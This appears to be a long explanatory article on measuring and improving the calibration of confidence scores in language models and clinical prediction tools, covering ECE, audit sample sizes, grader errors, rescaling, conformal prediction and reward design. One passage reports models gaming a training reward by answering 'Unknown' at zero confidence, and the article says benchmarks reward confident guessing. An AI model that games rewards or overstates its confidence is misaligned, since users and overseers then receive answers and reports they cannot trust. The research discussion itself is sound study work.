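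Chatbots' stated confidence scores cluster on a few values, which makes the problem worse. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured GPT-5.2 on a standard exam benchmark and found that going from 10 bins to 20 could change ECE by about 13% of its value. Most scores were 90, 95 or 100, so a small shift in a boundary moved a large share of the answers into a different bin. One partial remedy is to give every bin the same number of answers. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) does this, using a formula that gives 11 bins for 1,000 answers. Equal-sized bins do not help much when hundreds of answers share one score, because any boundary between those answers is arbitrary. Two providers' ECE figures are comparable only if both used the same cases and the same bins.

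Small bins also inflate ECE. If ten answers each have a 90% chance of being right, the share that turn out right will differ from 90% by 7 points on average, just by chance. ECE counts every gap as positive, so these chance gaps don't cancel out, and *V-ECE* (2026) notes that even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for a squared version of ECE, that this bias becomes negligible in large samples as long as the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. *V-ECE* proposes learning a correction to the model's confidence scores from one set of data and estimating calibration error by how much the correction helps on another. A poorly learned correction can only lower this estimate, so, unlike ECE, it tends to make a system look better calibrated than it is.

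### How many cases an audit needs

The number of cases limits how small an error the auditor can detect. If the true accuracy in a bin is a, estimating it to within d, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / d²

If a system is right on 95% of the answers in a group, an auditor needs about 456 answers from that group to estimate its accuracy to within 2 percentage points, and about 1,825 to estimate it to within 1. If only a fifth of the system's scores are near 95%, the auditor needs nearly 2,300 cases to get 456 answers with such scores.

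The same arithmetic gives a range of 64% to 86% for the accuracy of the 60 answers at 0.9. Since 90% is outside that range, the overconfidence is probably real. For the 40 answers at 0.6, the range is 45% to 75%. Their perfect match with the diagonal is weak evidence of calibration, because a system whose true accuracy at that level was 50% could easily have produced it.

Many published tests of calibration are too small. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 studies of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. Each study had 100 patients, and the model was perfectly calibrated by design. Even so, for patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the studies' estimates of the true risk ranged from about 60% to 100%. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 200 patients with the outcome and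 200 without it before drawing a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the required number of patients for each model, because it also depends on how the scores are distributed.

*External validation of clinical prediction models* simulated tests of a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg. One measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 when scores are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme. With 922 patients, of whom about 200 had a clot, the 95% confidence interval for the slope was 0.33 wide on average, about the distance from 0.84 to 1.17. AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, was much easier to estimate, with an interval only 0.09 wide from half as many patients. A small study can therefore show that a model ranks patients well while leaving its calibration very uncertain.

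Checking calibration for rare conditions takes far larger samples. If one patient in 100 has the condition, finding 200 of them takes about 20,000 patients. The metrics also look deceptively good. A system that gives every patient a 1% risk of such a condition has a Brier score of 0.0099, while one that gives everyone a 50% risk of a condition that half of them have scores 0.25, though neither system distinguishes between patients. Statisticians adjust for this with the scaled Brier score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the system's Brier score to that of a constant forecast at the overall rate. A scaled score of zero means the system does no better than the constant forecast, and the original 100 answers score slightly worse, at −0.04.

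Expected calibration error (ECE) can also be low when a system's risk estimates are wrong enough to change decisions. Suppose a system gives 10,000 patients a risk of 2%, and 40 of them (0.4%) turn out to have the disease. The system overstates the risk fivefold, but its ECE is only 0.016. If doctors order an invasive test at any risk above 1%, all 10,000 patients will have one, although the group's actual rate is well below that threshold.

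### Groups that an average hides

A reliability diagram can hide differences between groups of patients, like the one described earlier between teenagers and toddlers. If answers given with 0.6 confidence were right 80% of the time for half of the patients and 40% for the other half, the point would still lie on the diagonal.

Auditors can look for such differences by repeating the audit within each group. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, computes ECE separately for groups defined by characteristics such as race, sex and age. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) found such a difference in APACHE IV, which estimates the probability that a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. In a public set of American hospital records, APACHE IV was badly miscalibrated for African American patients but had almost no calibration error for Caucasian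 patients.

Small groups make these comparisons difficult. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of another model that predicts deaths in intensive care, found a calibration gap of 2.4 points among 895 Black patients and flagged the group for correction. If a tenth of those patients died, chance alone could produce a gap of about 2 points. Small samples also inflate ECE, so a minority group will tend to look worse calibrated than the majority even when the system is equally well calibrated for both. The average signed error (predicted risk minus observed rate) does not have this bias, but errors in opposite directions can cancel within a group.

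A model may also be miscalibrated for a group that nobody thought to check. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces an audit that automatically finds groups to check. It trains a large set of decision trees to predict the outcome, then groups together patients whom the trees treat alike. It measures the model's average error in each group on a separate sample, because searching one dataset for groups with large errors will turn up some by chance. The audit tests only groups with at least 100 cases, including at least 10 expected cases with the outcome and at least 10 without it, and lists the rest as untested.

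Modenesi and colleagues applied the audit to a version of an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted costs, and earlier research had shown that it understated the needs of Black patients, who incurred lower costs at the same level of illness. The researchers converted its scores into predictions of chronic illness and ran the audit on public synthetic data. They detected no overall error, but the scores were too low in a group that made up a third of the records and included many of the sickest patients, and too high elsewhere. Black patients were overrepresented in the underestimated group, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it. Raising everyone's scores in that group would help correct the underestimation but leave the racial gap.

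This method can miss errors that are unrelated to what predicts the outcome. In simulations with such errors, it performed worse than methods that build groups from the model's own mistakes. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, used a method of the latter type to test twelve language models on four benchmarks, and found that calibration often varied with the kind of question. Some models were off by a similar amount throughout a benchmark. Others were overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others, which made their calibration look better in the overall diagram than it was.

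### When the cases change

A system can pass an audit and later become miscalibrated even if the system hasn't changed. Doctors use an international tool to predict the risk of serious decline in patients with IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease. *Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN* found that the tool overestimated five-year risk for all but the lowest-risk patients, because newer drugs had improved their outlook. The covid-19 model that Riley and colleagues used in their simulation had done well in a test on 8,239 real patients in London, but they say it needs testing again because vaccines have since changed who becomes seriously ill.

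ECE can also change when the mix of cases changes, even if accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. Suppose the 100-answer system moves to a hospital where it reports 0.9 confidence on 90 of every 100 answers, up from 60. If it is still right 75% of the time at that level, its ECE rises from 0.09 to 0.135. An audit before purchase therefore needs follow-up checks on live cases.

### Answers without an agreed key

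All these calculations require each answer to be marked right or wrong. That is easy for a multiple-choice exam, but a free-text answer can be right in many ways, so researchers often compare it with reference answers or ask another language model to grade it. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text and found that only six used human graders. Of the other 61, only 14 had checked their automated grader against human grades.

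Grading errors can look like calibration errors. Suppose a grader rejects a third of the correct answers in the 100-answer example because their wording differs from the reference. Apparent accuracy falls from 75% to 50% for answers with a confidence score of 0.9, and from 60% to 40% for those with a score of 0.6. ECE rises from 0.09 to 0.32, although neither the answers nor the confidence scores have changed.

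Errors like these can also lead a developer to choose the wrong scores. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared language models' stated confidence with rescaled versions of it. They first graded the answers by exact match with a reference list, which rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. By those grades, the rescaled versions that did best in development beat the stated confidence by 0.239 on the Brier score. When people graded the same 141 answers, those versions were 0.103 worse than the stated confidence. A system that accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would have rejected 57 more correct answers per 100 with the rescaled scores, and only 8 more wrong ones. A repeat on new questions found a difference in the same direction, but it was only 0.017 and could have been due to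 chance.

The reason is that marking a correct answer wrong favors whichever score was lower. For one answer, let a and b be the two confidence scores. The grading error changes the difference between their Brier costs (a's minus b's) by

−2 × (a − b) × (grade − truth)

In one of their cases, a was 0.72, b was 1.00, and exact match gave a correct answer a grade of 0 instead of 1. This error changed the comparison by −0.56, in favor of the lower score. If a and b had been equal, the error would not have affected the comparison. A grader's overall error rate therefore does not show whether it will mislead an audit, because the effect depends on which answers it misgrades.

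A language model grader helps less if it sees only the same reference list. Feng and colleagues tested graders on 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but that people judged correct. Language models that saw only the references gave these answers average grades of about 0.3 out of 1, while models that also had retrieved facts gave between 0.65 and 0.78. Ilia and Aziz ranked seven confidence methods by AUROC for several small models, and found that poor graders most reduced the measured performance of the most informative scores. For one model answering ambiguous questions, P(True), which has the model judge whether its own answer is true, ranked first when people graded the answers, but its average rank was 6.4 out of seven with the least accurate automated graders.

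An auditor can correct for some of this by having people grade a sample of the same answers. If the automated grader accepts a share s of the answers that people call right and rejects a share r of those they call wrong,

true accuracy = (apparent accuracy + r − 1) / (s + r − 1)

In the example, s is two-thirds and r is 1, so an apparent accuracy of 50% becomes 75% again. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both shares from a human-graded sample and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the sample's limited size. The correction fails if the grader's error rates vary. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying one set of error rates to two different models can make the worse one look better, with high apparent certainty. For the same reason, an auditor should check whether the grader is more lenient with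 confident answers than with hesitant ones, and if so, estimate its error rates separately for each bin.

### Tests that go beyond matching frequencies

An ordinary audit cannot check the confidence score for a single case. Sys1Cal-v1, a dataset by Porcedda, allows this check by using questions with a known probability. One item describes a collection of 800 objects called zors and 200 called nifs, and asks whether an object picked at random is a zor. The right probability is 0.8, so the error is the distance between 0.8 and the model's answer. The dataset has 365 such items based on 92 problems, which range from stated probabilities to repeated updates on new evidence. Many problems appear in several forms, such as prose, a table or a ratio.

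Porcedda tested Jev, the model that returns only probabilities, and asked every question ten times. When Jev gave the probability that a statement was true, it was off by 0.08 on average. When it had to choose between "True" and "False", the average error was 0.24, mostly because it gave very high probabilities to statements that were only somewhat more likely than not. Rewording a problem changed the direct probability by an average of 0.04 and the probability for the choice by 0.10.

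The suppressed third option, "I don't know", would explain this pattern if Jev assigned it some probability and divided the rest between "True" and "False". A correction based on that idea halved the average error of the choice format, from 0.24 to 0.12, though Porcedda fitted it to the same items. The correction can change decisions. Suppose a wrong decision carries a loss of 100 and passing the case to a person carries a loss of 45. If Jev gives "True" a probability of 0.632, acting as if the statement were true has an expected loss of 36.8, so a system would do that. The correction lowers the probability to 0.400, which raises that expected loss to 60. Acting as if the statement were false has an expected loss of 40, so the system should do that instead.

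The items have known probabilities, but they are artificial, and many require arithmetic, so a model can fail because it calculates badly. Success would show that a model can report a probability contained in its input, not that it knows how likely it is to be wrong about a diagnosis.

An auditor can also test a model without knowing the right answers, by asking it several related questions and checking whether its answers obey the rules of probability. *Beyond Calibration* uses 160 items, such as a pair of sentences where the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Exactly one of three labels applies to each item, so the probabilities of "the label is X" and "the label is not X" should add up to 1, as should the probabilities of the three labels.

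The probabilities Jev gave for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what its random variation would produce. The open model Qwen3.8-27B was off by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from its token probabilities. With the token probabilities, it answered "no" to both in 196 of 480 pairs. Jev's largest errors came where it was least certain. When asked about the three labels separately, it gave probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, so they were too high overall. When asked to choose among the three in a single question, it gave probabilities that added up to 1 by design, but they differed from its separate answers by 0.09 on average. A hospital that sets a threshold using one form of question should therefore not apply that threshold to another form.

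*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports a similar check on a Qwen reasoning model, using questions that take two steps to answer. Answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right, so a model that has been told the answer to the first step should be at least as confident about the second step alone as about the whole question. Measured by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, the model's confidence was higher for the whole question than for the second step in 31% of cases. When the model stated its confidence instead, the share fell to 4.9%, but only because it gave nearly everything a score close to 100%, which left little room for one score to exceed the other. Its stated confidence was much worse calibrated than the agreement between samples.

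Passing a consistency test is weak evidence that scores are useful. With three possible labels, a system could give every label a probability of one-third and every negation two-thirds. These scores would satisfy all the rules in *Beyond Calibration*, even though they would be the same for every question.

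## Correcting scores and training models to report doubt

A hospital that finds its system overconfident can often correct the scores without changing the model. It uses past cases with known answers to work out a rule that turns each raw score into a more accurate one, then applies the rule to new cases. A provider can also train the model differently so that its raw scores are more accurate.

### Rescaling the scores

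Guo and colleagues, who found in 2017 that large image classifiers were overconfident, proposed a correction called temperature scaling. For a score p, the odds of being right are p / (1 − p), so a score of 0.9 has odds of 9. Temperature scaling raises the odds to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature:

corrected odds = (p / (1 − p))^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 moves every score away from it. The hospital chooses the temperature that gives the best log score on its past cases.

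In the 100-answer example, the system was right on 75% of the answers it scored at 0.9 and 60% of those it scored at 0.6. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds. This corrects the 0.9 scores to 0.75, as their odds fall from 9 to 3, but it also lowers the well-calibrated 0.6 scores to 0.55, as their odds fall from 1.5 to 1.22. The expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.09 to 0.02, but the system becomes underconfident about the answers it had scored at 0.6. Searching for a better temperature hardly helps, because the best log score comes at about 1.94, which is close to 2. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it cannot lower the high scores without also changing the others.

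Platt scaling, which John Platt developed in 1999 for an earlier kind of classifier, adds a second parameter:

ln(corrected odds) = A × ln(odds) + B

With A at 0.39 and B at 0.25, the corrected scores are 0.75 and 0.60, both exactly right. Two parameters can always fit two points, so this match doesn't show that the formula works for other scores. If the system later gave some answers a score of 0.8, the formula would change it to 0.69, whether or not 69% of those answers were right.

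Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower corrected one. It replaces each score with the share of past answers at that score that were right, and merges neighbouring groups when the higher-scored group was right less often. If 70% of the answers at 0.7 were right but only 60% of an equal number at 0.8, both groups would get 0.65. The method can fit errors of almost any shape, but it needs more cases than the other two methods, because with few cases it fits chance variation.

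None of these methods makes a system better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, as does Platt scaling when A is positive, so AUROC in the example stays at 0.58. Isotonic regression can create ties between scores. Abbasli and colleagues applied temperature scaling to GPT-4o's answers to questions built around common misconceptions. ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.118, but AUROC stayed at 0.408, which is worse than chance. A reviewer who started with the least confident answers would have tended to find fewer mistakes than one who picked answers at random.

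A correction can also make calibration worse. Abbasli and colleagues found that on trivia questions, Platt scaling cut the ECE of two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, from about 0.045 to about 0.01, but raised GPT-4's from 0.101 to 0.232 and GPT-4o's from 0.090 to 0.232. Temperature scaling changed the ECE of these four models by at most 0.006. Platt scaling made the GPT models worse even though the corrections had been properly fitted on separate questions, so a hospital that fits a correction on one set of cases needs another set to check that it works.

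The corrected score is also uncertain because it is estimated from a limited number of cases, just 60 answers for the 0.75 in the example. If the provider updates the model or the hospital's patients change, someone has to fit the correction again.

### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction, which Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik introduced in 1998, returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the emergency department wants its sets to contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. It has records of 99 children whose final diagnoses it knows and whom the developers did not use to build the system. A common version of the method has three steps:

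1. Run the system on each of the 99 children and record 1 minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis. A high value means that the system gave the truth a low probability.
2. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. (With n past cases, this is the value at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.) Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new child, return every diagnosis whose value is no higher than the cut-off, which here means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

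If the system gives a new child 0.62 for appendicitis, 0.22 for gastroenteritis, 0.11 for swollen lymph nodes and 0.05 for constipation, the set contains appendicitis and gastroenteritis. A child with 0.93 for appendicitis gets a set containing only appendicitis.

The guarantee comes from ranking the new child's value, which nobody knows yet, among the 99 others. If the 100 children are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new child's value is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. This holds even if the system's probabilities are uncalibrated or make no sense, although a poor system produces larger sets.

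The 90% is an average over children, so it does not apply to each child. If 80% of the patients are teenagers, whose sets contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, and the rest are toddlers, whose sets contain it 70% of the time, the overall rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The guarantee holds even though the rate for toddlers is 20 percentage points below 90%. The same can happen with sets of different sizes. If 60 of 100 children get a single diagnosis that is right 85% of the time, and the other 40 get longer sets that contain the right diagnosis 97.5% of the time, the overall rate is again 90%, but a doctor who reads a single diagnosis as "90% certain" would be overconfident.

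The guarantee is also an average over the sets of past cases a hospital might have. With 99 past cases, one hospital's rate would usually be between 83% and 95%. If the new patients differ from the past ones, for example because of a stomach virus outbreak, the children are no longer exchangeable and the guarantee no longer holds.

A hospital can calculate a separate cut-off for each group, which extends the guarantee to toddlers as a group if it has records of enough toddlers. It can also calculate a cut-off using only children who turned out to have appendicitis. The sets will then include appendicitis for at least 90% of such children, which is more relevant to the decision to send a child home. Because missing a case is harmful, the hospital might prefer 99%, which requires records of at least 99 children with appendicitis.

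A system could meet the guarantee with useless sets, by listing every possible diagnosis for 90% of patients and none for the rest, so an auditor should also check how large the sets are.

### Why models guess

Corrections adjust an existing model's scores. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three of whom worked at OpenAI, ask why models state falsehoods with confidence in the first place. The four researchers attribute this partly to how a model first learns language and partly to how developers test it afterwards.

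A language model first learns to imitate a large body of text. This teaches it things that follow patterns, such as spelling, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday from a pattern. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would misjudge whether a statement is valid. For facts without a pattern, the rate of false statements is at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, one should expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

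The proof assumes that the model is calibrated in an unusual sense, meaning roughly that it produces statements about as often as they occur in its training text. A model that never invents a birthday can't be calibrated in this sense, but its confidence scores still can be, because they are separate from how often it writes a statement. For example, a model can answer "I don't know" to every question about an obscure birthday and still be right on 90% of the answers it scores at 90%.

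*Innovation* (2026) points out a problem with an earlier version of this theory, by Kalai and Vempala, which defines a fact as whatever the source documents can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it were true. The 2025 paper avoids this problem by first dividing statements into valid and erroneous ones, though it assumes that all the training text is valid.

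Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model has a chance p of being right, a guess scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine graded this way. The tenth gave partial credit, but its scale could still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained made-up claims. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they tend to choose versions that guess.

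OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that better models will not eliminate the problem, because some questions have no available answer. It also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, since a model can always abstain.

### Charging for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target t in each test question and to grade accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). The expected score for answering is

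p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t, so the expected score from answering is positive only if p is above t. The penalty is 1 point when t is 0.5, 3 when t is 0.75, and 9 when t is 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would make it worth answering at anything above 67%.) The calculation is the same as for the treatment threshold, with a wrong answer as the harm.

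*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Nature* version) tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 short factual questions. It compared each model with a more cautious version of itself, which answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, every model's cautious version scored lower. Gemini's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who cared about leaderboards would have rejected the change. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for errors, the cautious method raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and also improved the other three models' scores. The method scored higher even when the question stated that there was no penalty, but then it picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

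Stating the penalty did not make the models good at identifying which questions they could answer correctly. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the cautious method, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question.

One objection to stating the penalty for a wrong answer in test questions is that people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing when a doctor asks a question that doesn't. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty are closer to real use. They defend stating it because the right penalty depends on the situation, so developers would never agree on a hidden one. If the question states the penalty, the exact figure matters less, because a good model should do well at any penalty.

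Another objection is that three grades are too few. "Probably appendicitis, but repeat the ultrasound" is neither a plain answer nor an abstention, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not account for such hedges or for errors of different severity. The scheme also does not produce a confidence score. An answer given at a target of 0.75 shows only that the model acted as if its chance of being right was above 75%, which does not help a doctor whose threshold is 10%.

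The effect of new grading on the models is also untested. The experiment shows that the proposed scores would favor a more cautious method, but not that developers would adopt the scores or that models trained to do well on them would guess less elsewhere. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest adding a calibration score to every leaderboard, which they consider compatible with the new grading. Their proposal is easier to adopt because it keeps the existing scores, but those scores would still reward guessing.

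### Building the penalty into training

Many developers train models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a question, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to produce whatever earned a high one. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing just as the tests do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer, then an analysis of its uncertainty, then a confidence score q. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

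reward = z − (q − z)²

The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and that 1 or 0. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance p of being right. That expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², which grows with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

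With the Brier score alone, a model could earn the maximum reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding a correctness term doesn't remove this incentive if the Brier term counts twice as much. The best expected reward for an honest attempt is then p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. A deliberate mistake at zero confidence earns 0, which is more than the model can expect from an honest attempt at a question it would probably get wrong.

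Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models learn to do this. They trained a small Qwen model on questions about a set of documents, some of which they had removed to make the questions harder. Trained for correctness alone, the model answered 63% of the easy questions and 21% of the hard ones correctly. The reward from Damani and colleagues gave 63% and 20%. Doubling the Brier term gave 53% and 10%, and using the log score instead gave 20% and 2%. On one set of mathematics problems, the last two rewards reduced accuracy almost to zero. Some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. These models gave up on questions they could have answered, as well as on hard ones, where admitting ignorance can be the right response.

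Tan and colleagues also show that safe rewards of this kind are closely related to the confidence targets. Suppose stating a confidence of c means accepting every bet with a target t below c, where each bet gains 1 point for a right answer and loses t / (1 − t) points for a wrong one. Adding up those bets with a weight of 2(1 − t) gives 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is the reward above. Training a model on this reward is in effect training it on every target at once, with more weight on the low ones.

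### Accuracy and new tasks

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions of the same document-based type. They tested it on similar questions and on six sets of other questions, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science. For comparison, they trained a separate classifier to predict when the conventionally trained model was right.

| Training | Similar questions: accuracy | Similar questions: ECE | Other questions: accuracy | Other questions: ECE |
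|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On similar questions, the new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On other questions, it halved the model's initial error, while conventional training increased it. But an ECE of 0.21 is still far too large for a doctor to take the scores literally.

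Most of the improvement in calibration came from the new reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its expected calibration error (ECE) on similar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the model trained with the new reward to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened its responses from 249 tokens to 113. Even with the analysis, this model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

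Training on mathematics gave less clear results. The new reward cut ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy, but the separate classifier also reached 0.10 and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A hospital with one well-defined task may therefore do as well with a classifier, though it would have to run a second large model. Damani and colleagues also showed the model 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before reinforcement learning. This lowered ECE on other subjects to 0.18, from 0.25 with the new reward alone, but accuracy on those subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

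The loss of accuracy can be larger for other models. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the training on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and its accuracy on mathematics was 52.1%, compared with 59.5% for conventional training. In Lee and Lee's own method, the model also gives a confidence score for its reasoning. It loses reward for any gap between the two scores if the answer is right, and for having been confident in its reasoning if the answer is wrong. This raised accuracy to 56.7%. On reasoning and factual questions unlike those in training, their method had an ECE of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the method of Damani and colleagues and 0.53 for conventional training.

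Some of that gain may come from lowering confidence on all answers. With the added penalties, the reward is no longer a proper scoring rule. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model whose answer has a 50% chance of being right earns the highest expected reward by stating 40%. A model that is overconfident on new tasks will look better calibrated after a general reduction in confidence, even if it has learned nothing about which answers are doubtful. For the Qwen model that Damani and colleagues used, Lee and Lee report that ECE on new tasks fell from 0.50 with conventional training to 0.16, but AUROC rose only from 0.50 to 0.54, barely better than chance. A newer Qwen model did get better at identifying doubtful answers, with its AUROC on new tasks rising from 0.55 to 0.69.

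The models in these experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models, and they answered questions that a program could grade. None of the experiments used patient records or legal files. If correct answers were graded as wrong during training, the model would lose reward for them and learn to state too little confidence.

Reinforcement learning is unnecessary for some high-stakes tasks. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that if developers know the right option for every training case, they can train the model directly on a proper scoring rule, which has the same optimum as reinforcement learning and avoids the noise of sampling answers. Past appendicitis cases with confirmed diagnoses would allow this. Reinforcement learning is useful when the records show only how the chosen action turned out. If a company wrongly sends a complaint to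 the billing team, for example, it learns that the choice was wrong but not which team was right.

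## How well scores track correctness on general questions

Without such corrections, language models state too much confidence on average. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, put thousands of questions to eleven models. On average the models stated 88% confidence, and 79% of their answers were right. Weighting each set of questions by its size lowers these figures to 81% and 72% but leaves the same nine-point gap. The researchers preregistered their analysis plan, which gave them less room to pick out striking comparisons afterwards.

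The five reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, are DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six, which the study calls chat models, are Claude Haiku 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. All eleven date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models.

On multiple-choice questions, each model wrote brief reasoning, chose an answer and gave a probability for every option. The researchers used the probability of the top option as the model's confidence, rescaling the probabilities if they did not add up to 1. On true-or-false questions, the model gave one number for its answer. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted only questions that all eleven models had answered in a readable format, which left 86 of the 230 logic questions.

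### Hard and easy questions

The nine-point average combines large errors in opposite directions. The table gives averages calculated from the eleven models' individual figures, and the range of their expected calibration errors (ECE).

| Question set | Answers right | Average confidence | ECE, best to worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions | 96% | 91% | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test | 94% | 82% | 0.07 to 0.24 |
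| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| Logic questions from the LSAT, a US law school entrance test | 59% | 84% | 0.01 to 0.57 |
| Predicting a person's age at death | 53% | 61% | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Judging answers that the researchers supplied | 52% | 69% | 0.02 to 0.45 |

The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the rest. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

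Most question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one, LifeEval, that changes only the difficulty. A typical question says that an American man has lived to at least 25, and asks the model to guess his age at death and state how likely the guess is to be within 5 years of the truth. Other versions change the sex, the age already reached, or the margin, which can be 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true probability for a guess of k and a margin of r:

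P = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the chance that such a person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. With a margin of 1 year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. Each question included the margin, but the models adjusted their confidence too little in response.

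In the test behind the table's last row, models rated answers they had not written. About half of the answers were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4's confidence averaged 96% across all the answers, while o3's averaged 54%, close to the share that were true. The prompt described each answer as the model's own earlier reply, which may have raised the scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite research showing that chatbots are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

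### What reasoning models do better

On LifeEval, the reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models, although the two groups' guesses were about equally good. The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and a slope of 1 means it does not fall at all. The average slope was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of almost exactly 1 because its confidence, which averaged 80%, hardly varied with the margin.

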